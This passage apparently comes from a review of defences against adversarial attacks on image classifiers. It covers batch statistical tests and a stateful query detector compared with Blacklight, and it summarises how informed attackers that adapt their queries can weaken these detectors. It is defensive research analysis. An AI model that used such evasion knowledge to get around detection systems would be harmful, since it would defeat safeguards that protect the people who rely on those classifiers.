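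| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The measure that looked perfect against an unaware attacker lost most of its value against an informed one. This is a good reason not to choose between detectors based on how they perform against unaware attackers. Combining the two measures worked much better, and larger batches made up for the attacker's knowledge.

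These results are for batches made up entirely of attacks. When only 10 of the 50 images were attacks, the combined test flagged 35% of batches, even though the attacker did not know about the test. A test using only the spread of features flagged 78%, but an informed attacker can suppress that measure most easily. If attacks are rare, most batches will contain at most one attack.

An alarm also doesn't identify which images in a batch are attacks. An operator who tests 10,000 clean images a day in batches of ten would get up to 50 false alarms and have to check up to 500 images to clear them. Harmless changes, such as a new camera, can also set off the alarm, because the test detects any difference from the clean images that affects its two measures.

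### Catching the search for an adversarial example

Detectors that look for similar queries can mistake footage from a fixed camera for an attack, because successive frames are nearly identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second stage that examines the network's probabilities. These tend to drift during an attack, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, but vary without a trend over a series of similar, harmless frames.

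The researchers mixed queries from five published attacks with ordinary photographs and camera frames, and tested the system with a small CNN on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On average, it caught essentially all of the attack queries on both datasets, with false-alarm rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. An earlier detector, Blacklight, caught 97% and 91% with its default settings, but its false-alarm rates were 31% and 42%, mainly because of the camera frames. The new system typically detected an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Without a defence, the attacks they measured needed at least 20,000 queries to succeed.

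The 6% is hard to interpret because the paper defines the false alarm rate both as a share of harmless queries and as a share of flagged queries. With 7,000 harmless images, the first definition would mean 420 false alarms, far more than the second would if attack queries are a small part of the traffic.

Lee and colleagues tested only the first stage of the new system against informed attackers. They used two attacks that adapted their queries to avoid the similarity check, with 20 starting images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Neither attack produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded 35% and 55% of the time on ImageNet. Both failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show that the new system is better.

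If an attack fails on all 20 images, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for error rates. The system also does not protect against a transfer attack that submits a single image, because it needs a sequence of queries to detect an attack.
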